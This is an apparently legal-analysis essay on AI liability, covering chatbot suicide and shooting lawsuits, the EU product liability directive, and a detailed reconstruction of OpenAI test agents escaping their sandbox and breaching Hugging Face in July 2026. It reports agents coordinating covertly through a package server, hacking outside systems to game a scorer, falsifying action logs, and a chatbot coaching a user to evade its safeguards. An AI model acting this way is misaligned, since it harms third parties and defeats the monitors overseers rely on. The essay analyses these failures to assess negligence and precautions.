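A chatbot resembles both the book and the loader. Its answers are words, but a company chose how it remembers users, how readily it agrees with them and when it stops. Courts have been separating content from design in cases about social media. The companies in those cases rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people post, and on the First Amendment's speech protections. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harming a young user. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) quotes the judge's finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design features harmed her "regardless of any of the content".

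The verdict helps people suing AI companies less than it may seem to. In 2023 the judge in the Los Angeles litigation dismissed the strict product liability claims and let negligence claims continue, so a plaintiff can win an argument about design without a court ruling that the software is a product. Meta is also appealing the verdict. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026), it is appealing another jury's verdict in New Mexico too, where the damages started at $375 million and a judge later added more than $500 million.

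Section 230 fits chatbots poorly because the company's own system writes the answers. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the law is highly unlikely to protect AI companies. The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle to lawsuits, especially when plaintiffs object to what a chatbot said rather than to a missing age check.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first important ruling came in a case about Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after becoming obsessed with a chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the company and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. She alleged that the app was defective because it imitated a human companion and did too little to protect children. The company's founders had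 previously built a chatbot at Google, and Garcia alleged, as evidence that the risks were already known, that Google had considered the technology too risky to release. The companies replied that chatbot output is protected speech and that the app is not a product.

In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the missing age check, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

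Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. National Law Review treats the ruling as deciding that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The order's wording supports the first interpretation, but Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. No court later found that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

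Garcia's case ended before a decision on the merits. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* confirms that Character.AI and Google agreed in early 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits. Later that year Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

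The company had financial problems besides the lawsuits. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports, citing court papers, that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely on computing and salaries. It listed assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each, and hoped to use the bankruptcy to settle all remaining legal claims together. An injured family that wins its case may now have to wait for payment alongside other creditors, because even a generous liability rule provides little compensation when the defendant is judgment-proof, or unable to pay the full damages it might owe.

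### Raine v. OpenAI and the California cases

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT was a defective product that gave their son detailed instructions for suicide, and that OpenAI failed to warn parents of known dangers. To show that OpenAI knew of the dangers, they cite its shortened safety testing and allege that its own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm without ending the conversations.

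OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its court filing, which Thubron quotes, the company blames his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI notes that its terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. It also claims that Adam told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, that people around him had ignored his cries for help, and that he had increased the dose of a medicine that worsened his depression.

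The misuse argument looks weak because manufacturers must allow for misuse they can foresee, and a company that bans questions about suicide evidently expects some users to ask them. The causation argument is better, but in California the family only has to show that the defect was a substantial factor in the death, which it can be even if the user was vulnerable.

No court has decided either point. In February 2026 the San Francisco court ordered twelve cases, including Raine, to proceed together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists eight of them from the plaintiffs' motion. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In four, the plaintiffs also argue that ChatGPT broke California's criminal law against encouraging suicide and that OpenAI was therefore negligent. In its filings in these cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software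 based service".

A related dispute concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Their estates are suing OpenAI separately, and his alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked a federal court to stop his estate's case because of hers. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, reasoning that whether the chatbot's design caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his suicide. The ruling was procedural, but it shows how one alleged defect can require separate proof of causation for each death.

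The most detailed allegations of prior knowledge come from a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe. Her complaint, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), concerns a former boyfriend who stalked her. She alleges that when he asked GPT-4o whether he needed help, it told him he was a "level 10 in sanity." She also alleges that in August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and closed his account, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. Doe says she reported him in November and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing. If she can prove this, restoring the account was ordinary carelessness rather than a defect in the model, so a complete account of the case needs negligence as well as product liability.

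### The Tumbler Ridge and Florida shootings

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. Victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have filed 41 lawsuits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California.

The plaintiffs complain about ChatGPT's answers and about what OpenAI's staff did. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports their allegation that ChatGPT engaged with the shooter's violent fantasies and mental health struggles. Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to present violent scenarios as fiction to get past its safeguards. A chatbot's tendency to explain how to defeat its own safeguards is a good candidate for a design defect because the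 fix is obvious, though it may be hard to make reliable.

OpenAI closed the shooter's first account in June 2025 over violent content but didn't tell the police, and the shooter opened a second one. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI says the messages did not meet its threshold of imminent and credible risk. In April, Altman published a letter regretting that the company had not alerted the authorities, but this is not an admission that it had a legal duty to do so.

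On 18 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits. It argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's conversations, that ChatGPT is a changing online service rather than a fixed, tangible product, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. One plaintiff had invoked the California rule that psychotherapists must act to protect people a patient threatens. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

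That is a fair objection to extending the rule automatically, but it doesn't apply to the claim about ChatGPT's replies, which doesn't depend on a special duty to call the police. The argument that software is not a product because it keeps changing also seems weak, since frequent updates give the maker more chances to correct a defect than a car manufacturer has.

In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the parties to make most of the sealed material public, apart from details such as instructions for making weapons. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she rejected all three of OpenAI's grounds for sealing it, including the Canadian police investigation. She called ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental health problems "a central issue", but did not find that they were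 defective or that they caused the shooting. A hearing on OpenAI's request to move the cases to British Columbia was set for 17 December.

OpenAI is making similar arguments about the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which a gunman killed two people. The accused had used ChatGPT beforehand. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's position that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. The defence is stronger here if ChatGPT gave only facts anyone could find in a library, because a safer design would then have to withhold ordinary information from everyone. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too.

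### Florida and the eight states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The ten counts include strict liability, negligence, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, according to National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026). The alleged defects include weak parental controls and age checks. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI knew of serious risks and suppressed internal warnings. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool and "is not responsible" for a university shooting.

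On 28 September Uthmeier went much further, asking the court to forbid OpenAI, for the time being, to develop any new model without independent safeguards and approval. He also asked the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations. In his motion, quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), Uthmeier cites the Hugging Face break-in and recent calls by Altman and others for more safety, and writes that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

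The motion makes clever use of Altman's support for common rules, but that support does not mean he consents to a Florida judge controlling his company's research. The motion also carelessly accuses OpenAI of providing "a service without fully knowing how it works" while elsewhere calling ChatGPT a "product", a difference that matters to the strict liability count. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models and would work with states on common standards. The judge had not ruled when FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported the request.

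On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The attorneys general say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that as a result it reinforces delusions and helps people plan violence. They rely mainly on consumer protection and public nuisance laws. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, adds that the states want court orders barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they share human values.

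Consumer protection law is attractive to states because it generally covers services as well as products, and an attorney general can often seek penalties for a misleading safety claim without proving that it injured a particular person. The states' evidence about knowledge is partly indirect. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) describes references to the families' lawsuits and to cybersecurity incidents, and Arizona's argument that OpenAI let commercial priorities overshadow safety. OpenAI points to its protections for young users and says "no system is perfect". The available reports describe no ruling on the merits in any of the eight cases.

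### Europe's new directive

Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a European product liability law from 1985, expressly treats software as a product, whether it comes on a device or runs on the company's servers. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and older products remain under the old law. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

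A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users and whether the product can keep learning after release. The victim does not have to propose an alternative design.

The victim must still prove defect, damage and causation, but several presumptions make this easier. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the type of harm the victim suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect. For example, if the family of a user who died by suicide proved that a chatbot had no working safeguard against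 encouraging suicide, they could use this presumption to establish causation.

The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. This should make a considerable difference in countries such as Germany, where a judge in a civil case must normally be convinced of a fact and likelihood is not enough. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

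A manufacturer can still escape liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It doesn't matter what its own engineers knew or how much it would have cost to find out. The period considered includes the time when the product remains under the manufacturer's control, which may be the whole life of a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers. Member states can remove this defence for particular kinds of product under certain conditions.

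The defence covers only unknown risks, so a developer that knows its agents sometimes deceive users cannot rely on it, even if nobody has found a reliable fix. If the court decides that people were entitled to expect a safer product, the company must compensate the victim. In an American state that requires proof of an alternative design, a victim of the same agent may get nothing. The European rule therefore better addresses the concern that AI systems are uniquely dangerous, but only when the danger is already known and the product is on the market.

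### Models that nobody sells

American strict product liability covers companies that sell or otherwise distribute products. Courts have extended it to rented goods, free samples and demonstration models, but in those cases the product had left the maker's hands. An AI model kept inside the company for testing has no buyer or outside user, and it may never legally become a product.

The July break-in is an awkward case for product liability because one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale. Hugging Face could argue that the agents' behaviour revealed a defect in a commercial product. OpenAI could answer that it had disabled safeguards that customers get, and that the harm came from a version nobody could buy. Hugging Face's argument would be even harder to make about the other model, the research prototype.

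Product liability mostly covers physical injury and property damage, so a hacked company would have as much trouble recovering purely financial losses as it would in a negligence claim. Emotional harm may not qualify either. Mondaq cites a December 2025 ruling in which a New York federal court dismissed claims over addictive gambling software because the state's product liability law requires physical injury.

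The European directive has a similar gap. A manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting into service includes a product's first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A lawyer could argue that this covers internal testing, but the words fit a newly installed machine better than an experiment. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so Hugging Face could not use it to recover its own losses even if OpenAI had run the test in the EU.

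Florida and the eight states are trying instead to reach unreleased models through court orders about future development. But consumer protection laws mainly govern what companies tell and sell to the public, and a nuisance claim would require a judge to accept that developing a model in California endangers people in Iowa or Florida before anyone there can use it. A break-in during a test makes that danger easier to believe, but the victim would still have to rely on negligence for compensation.

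## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

On 26 August 2026, five weeks after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI published a technical report that gives the times of dozens of events. Readers can use it to work out what the company's staff knew and decided between May and July. For each decision, a court applying the Hand test would ask what precaution was available, how burdensome it would have been and how much harm it would have prevented. The table is based on OpenAI's account.

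| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another on the package server, then reached the internet through it | A team noticed, but the route stayed open |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server during a hacking test | Investigated an alert and let the test run on |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Found the compromise, made repairs and resumed hacking tests |
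| 8–10 July | Got back onto the internet and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | Nothing on record |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing on record |
| 16–17 July | Turned back to OpenAI's own network | Read Hugging Face's announcement of an intrusion and asked whether OpenAI's data was safe |
| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Answered an alert, stopped the test, traced the attack to its own agents and told the public |

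### Late May: a team sees the first signs

The events that led to the intrusion began in May, when OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, a method that gives a model tasks and strengthens behaviour that scores well. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because they depended on files that the agents had no permitted way to fetch. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and agents began using the server as a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server.

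Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't explain what the team did about it. Agents were using the server to reach outside websites again on 4 June, so nobody had closed the route.

The team could have told the security staff, who could have closed the route and paused the training runs until they understood what the agents were doing. This would have taken some engineering time and perhaps delayed research by a week or two. A pause in May could have produced a less practised agent, though nobody can say how much less, and it would not have removed the flaws that agents found later. The prototype behind most of the July attack trained while the message board and the internet access were available. OpenAI's later review of the training found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for cheating and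 for using improvised channels to cooperate. OpenAI thinks this probably made agents think of a message board more readily in July.

In the technical report, OpenAI concedes only that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it says they "should have", a stronger admission that would be more useful to a plaintiff.

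### 27 June: the test continues

On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

The responders had some reason not to stop for every alarm, since a hacking test sets off hacking alarms and would never finish if they did. But they had seen the agents attacking the equipment around the test, when the assignment was to attack particular programs.

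Stopping the run would have done little harm, because OpenAI could have repeated it later. It would also have given someone a reason to inspect the server more closely. Agents had gained administrator access the day before and kept it until 5 July, so an inspection might have revealed the compromise a week earlier. But a later run could still have found another flaw, so without a wider review, stopping this one would probably have delayed the attack on Hugging Face rather than prevented it.

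### 5–7 July: two days of repairs

After the server failed late on 4 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that the agents had taken over the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog, which makes the software. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and a few minutes after midnight UTC an agent was on the internet again.

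OpenAI says the leaders handling this incident did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. But one team had seen agents using it in May, and responders had identified it again on 27 June. This information did not reach the people who decided to resume. Large organisations often fail in this way, but the failure is a poor defence, because the law generally treats what employees learn in their work as known to their employer.

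OpenAI could have postponed the hacking tests until they could run without the package server. Engineers could have installed the necessary software in advance, though this would have made the tests somewhat less convenient and less realistic. It would also have delayed the evaluation of a new model, but the company does not estimate by how much. The precaution was feasible, since OpenAI did much the same on 20 July, when it cut the research environment off from the server and at first denied its agents all outbound network access.

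It would also have had a good chance of working. On 9 July an agent broke out of its sandbox into the host machine and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked it until it exploited the package server. Without that server, this attempt would have failed and the agents would have needed another way out. They might have found one in the following days, but of all the precautions on record, this is the one a plaintiff could most easily prove would more likely than not have prevented the harm.

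### 8–20 July: nobody is watching

Today's models usually write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called a chain of thought. OpenAI already had automated monitors reading these texts in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it did not run them on the July tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Extending the monitors to a few more tests would have taken computing power and staff time, but not much for a company of OpenAI's size.

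The claim needs some discounting because it is about the system OpenAI had in late August, after its researchers had used hindsight to make their monitors better at recognising this type of behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June somebody received one and let the test continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring would probably have stopped the attack under this rule, but might not have under the June practice.

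On 16 July Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI asked whether its agents might be the intruders, although agents had taken over OpenAI's package server less than two weeks before. Checking the logs would have taken little effort and could have caught the agents while they were still moving through OpenAI's network, though the intrusion at Hugging Face had already ended on 13 July.

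The alert that led staff to end the test came on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents had got back onto the internet. It concerned their activity inside OpenAI, and staff began stopping the test five and a half hours later. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, contacted Hugging Face and realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

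### Protections that OpenAI's customers already had

The best support for Klonick's view is OpenAI's comparison of the test with its commercial products. Customers' agents run with several protections that the July agents lacked, and OpenAI lists the absence of these protections among the causes of the break-in. Some of the protections would have been more useful than others.

The classifiers that look for dangerous hacking would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, but they would also have flagged the assigned tasks, because ExploitGym consists of hacking. The flags would therefore have done little to help staff tell whether an agent had gone beyond the test.

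A feature called auto-review is more promising. Before an agent takes an action that needs special permission, a second model checks the action and can block it. In principle the reviewer could allow attacks on the assigned program and block all others, so the test would still measure what it was meant to. OpenAI tried auto-review on records of the July agents and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it examined.

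The easiest protection to add is a set of standing instructions to stay within bounds. Together with the software that surrounds the agents in commercial use, these instructions produced the hundredfold fall in attacks on outside systems that OpenAI measured after the break-in. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If a hundredfold reduction had applied to each of them separately, seven would have remained, with far fewer partners to share discoveries with. But the agents influenced one another. A single agent started the July message board, and most of those that found it during the attack joined in, so nobody can infer the size of the attack from how one agent tends to behave on its own.

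OpenAI could also have changed the tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the outside review by METR and Redwood Research, reports that the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Dropping every unsolved task would deprive a developer of an important warning if its model suddenly became able to solve one. Much less would be lost by letting agents report that a task is impossible and rewarding them when they are right. OpenAI is now training its models to report impossible tasks.

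Most of these precautions were cheap, and OpenAI already used several of them elsewhere. Based on this evidence, a jury could reasonably find the company careless.

### What carelessness explains less well

OpenAI repaired its server in early July, but the agents got around the repairs within about a day of the tests resuming. Between late June and mid-July, they found at least three previously unknown flaws in the server software and more in Hugging Face's own systems. Hugging Face had no part in designing the test and was running a commercial service with security meant for human attackers. The agents gained administrative control across several groups of its servers less than 13 hours after they were first able to run code on one of its machines. They ran code on 41 production servers in all and copied four private code repositories.

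OpenAI's lesson from the intrusion is the conventional one of using several independent barriers. That lesson supports the ordinary-firm view only if enough ordinary barriers can contain such agents. OpenAI has added many barriers since July, but it is impossible to tell from the July record whether they are enough. The record does suggest that reasonable care now requires more than it did when patching and restarting a compromised server was a normal response.

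The cooperation between agents is harder to explain by a skipped precaution. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, and nobody told them to work together. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. One agent acted as coordinator and, while it was active, gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments. Others acted as recruiters, looking for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressing them to run experiments that would help the group but probably ruin their own scores.

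OpenAI traces this behaviour to its own choices. It had trained the research prototype for persistence and collaboration, and models that had learned to cooperate through an official tool began to cooperate without it. In one training run that contributed to the prototype, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on. But persistence and collaboration also make agents useful for long tasks, and OpenAI does not claim to know how to reliably train for the wanted cooperation without the unwanted kind. The training decision behind the message board is therefore harder to call careless than the failure to run a monitor.

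Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI sells, rather than on the prototype. One of these agents reproduced the attack on a Hugging Face server.

Many agents also recognised in their written reasoning that they were going too far. One wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then noted that it might still lead to a solution. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then treated the message as authorisation and carried on. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in quickly.

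Other agents refused to take part. One wrote that the conduct it saw on the board was "clearly unethical", and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. A model's written reasoning may not fully reveal what drives its behaviour, but these passages make it unlikely that the agents lacked a rule against hacking strangers. They could state the rule but often broke it. OpenAI's later experiment shows that instructions and surrounding software can make breaches much rarer. It does not show that a developer can train a model to follow such limits whenever it identifies them, which is the kind of control Newton says is missing.

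### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers, as the first accounts had said. Within hours of setting up the July message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as correct answers. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and this led them to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other test runs that would reveal how the scorer worked.

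They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI used its own version, which did not make that check, so many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had what they needed for a passing score.

Weil had taken some comfort from how narrow the agents' goal was. The review supports him on the goal, since nearly everything the agents did was about passing the test, but their means became much broader. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and instead collected access, credentials and other things that might be useful to the group. A narrow goal therefore limits what agents do less than it first appears, because almost any resource could conceivably help someone pass a test.

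Some of the agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues studied, at least 20% showed a clear interest in doing this, and about 7% disguised some of their recorded actions. Every case the reviewers found was a small experiment aimed at the automated scorer, not at human investigators. But a technique that deceives a scorer could also deceive a monitor, and the precautions discussed above depend heavily on monitors.

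The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. The company set the period they examined and could remove non-public information from what they published, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. There was far too much material for them to read, so they relied for most of the analysis on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they cannot rule out that these agents misled them. They did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One reviewer, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the episode "a major warning shot" and feared that it might be the last one.

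### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and business arms, in San Francisco. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Hugging Face's chief executive instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

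At least in his rhetoric, California Attorney General Bonta clearly treats AI companies as ordinary firms. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says AI developers must act safely and lawfully "like any business". KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that Bonta compared AI models with cars and toys at a press conference.

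Bonta's case still depends on the models being dangerous. He alleges that they behave unpredictably and often take destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task, and he quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also cites OpenAI's own research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The more dangerous OpenAI knew its agents to be, the more care it owed and the harder it is to claim that nobody foresaw the attack. But if supervision does get harder as models improve, better practice at OpenAI may not be enough, and Bonta's comparison with toys becomes less apt.

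Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS notes that this is more than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The figure of 80 incidents undermines OpenAI's description in August of the July events as "an outlier scenario". It is weaker evidence about which view of AI companies is right. If most of the incidents happened before OpenAI rebuilt its defences and came from the same few weaknesses, they would suggest careless security, but if they continued at a similar rate afterwards, they would suggest that even competent containment is not working. Outsiders cannot tell without dates and descriptions, and Bonta says OpenAI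 refused to give details of every incident it knew about. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

His complaint differs from OpenAI's account on one fact. He writes that OpenAI itself claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August report, OpenAI says that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI's version is a little more flattering to the company, but even in that version the agents went unnoticed for more than a week.

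OpenAI replied that California seems to be singling it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company says it has been open about the problem and has strengthened its safeguards. Bonta, however, said in September that his office was also examining OpenAI's rival Anthropic, TheWrap reports. As a legal defence, pointing to other labs is weak, because an industry's shared habits have not been a complete excuse since *The T.J. Hooper*. It is more interesting as an argument about the technology, because if every leading developer has the problem, either they all cut corners or ordinary care does not solve it.

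Fifteen other states, most with Republican attorneys general, had already written to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing and stop such tests until it could show that they were safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement of the letter, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, describes the research prototype as a model that OpenAI "released". OpenAI had not released it, which makes a consumer protection claim harder.

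California tries to avoid that difficulty by attacking OpenAI's public statements. Bonta alleges that the company told people it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, and that those assurances were misleading even if nobody could buy the prototype. In its nuisance claim, the state challenges the testing itself, arguing that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of testing unsafely. OpenAI will presumably answer that the tests exist to make its products safer, which is a good reason to run them but hardly justifies running them without the monitors the company already had.

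The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each person misled by a safety statement, as California courts have sometimes done in other cases, the total could be enormous. Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and he wants a court to order it to change its practices. That order would matter most for future tests, because a judge would have to decide which safeguards OpenAI must have before it runs dangerous agents again. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported on the suit.

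## Other incidents from 2018 to 2026

Other incidents offer a rough check on OpenAI's claim that every major AI lab has found the same problem, and they help separate failures that any technology company might have from those that seem peculiar to AI agents. The same four questions apply to each incident: whether the firm knew of the hazard, whether a standard precaution was missing, whether the system did something its makers had not anticipated, and whether the precaution would have been enough.

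The first two answers show whether the firm was careless, and the last matters most to the special-danger view. The answers in the table vary in quality because federal investigators examined the Uber crash and a jury heard the evidence about Tesla, but most of the later answers rest on the companies' own accounts.

| Incident | Hazard known? | Standard precaution missing? | Unanticipated behaviour? | Would the precaution have been enough? |
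|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car kills a pedestrian, 2018 | Yes, in general | Yes: emergency braking, a second operator | Partly | Very probably |
| Tesla on Autopilot kills a bystander, 2019 (verdict 2025) | Yes | Yes: limiting Autopilot to suitable roads | No | Disputed |
| Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian, 2023 | Not clearly | Yes: staying put after a collision | Yes | For the dragging, yes |
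| Deaths linked to chatbots, 2024–26 | Alleged | Alleged | Disputed | Unproven |
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Partly | Yes: a test for flattery | In its degree | For this update, probably |
| Grok praises Hitler, July 2025 | Yes | Yes: testing new instructions | Partly | Probably |
| Grok undresses real people, January 2026 | Yes | Yes: refusing such requests | No | Mostly |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Yes: several | Yes | For this attack, probably |
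| Claude models breach outside organisations, 2026 | In general | Yes: a closed network, live monitoring | Yes | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| Meta and OpenAI models in tests by the same contractor, 2026 | In general | Yes: a closed network | Yes | Probably |
| OpenAI's agents reach government sites, including Australia's Medicare portal, 2026 | Probably | Not established | Yes | Not established |
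| Agents deceive strangers in UK government tests, July 2026 | Partly | Yes: network limits, live monitoring | Yes | Yes, but the test would have been less realistic |

### Accidents on the road

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, states that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its classification of her changed between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her movements, so it could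 not predict that she would cross the car's path.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had designed it to do to prevent hard braking after false alarms. The operator in the driver's seat should have taken over, but she was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

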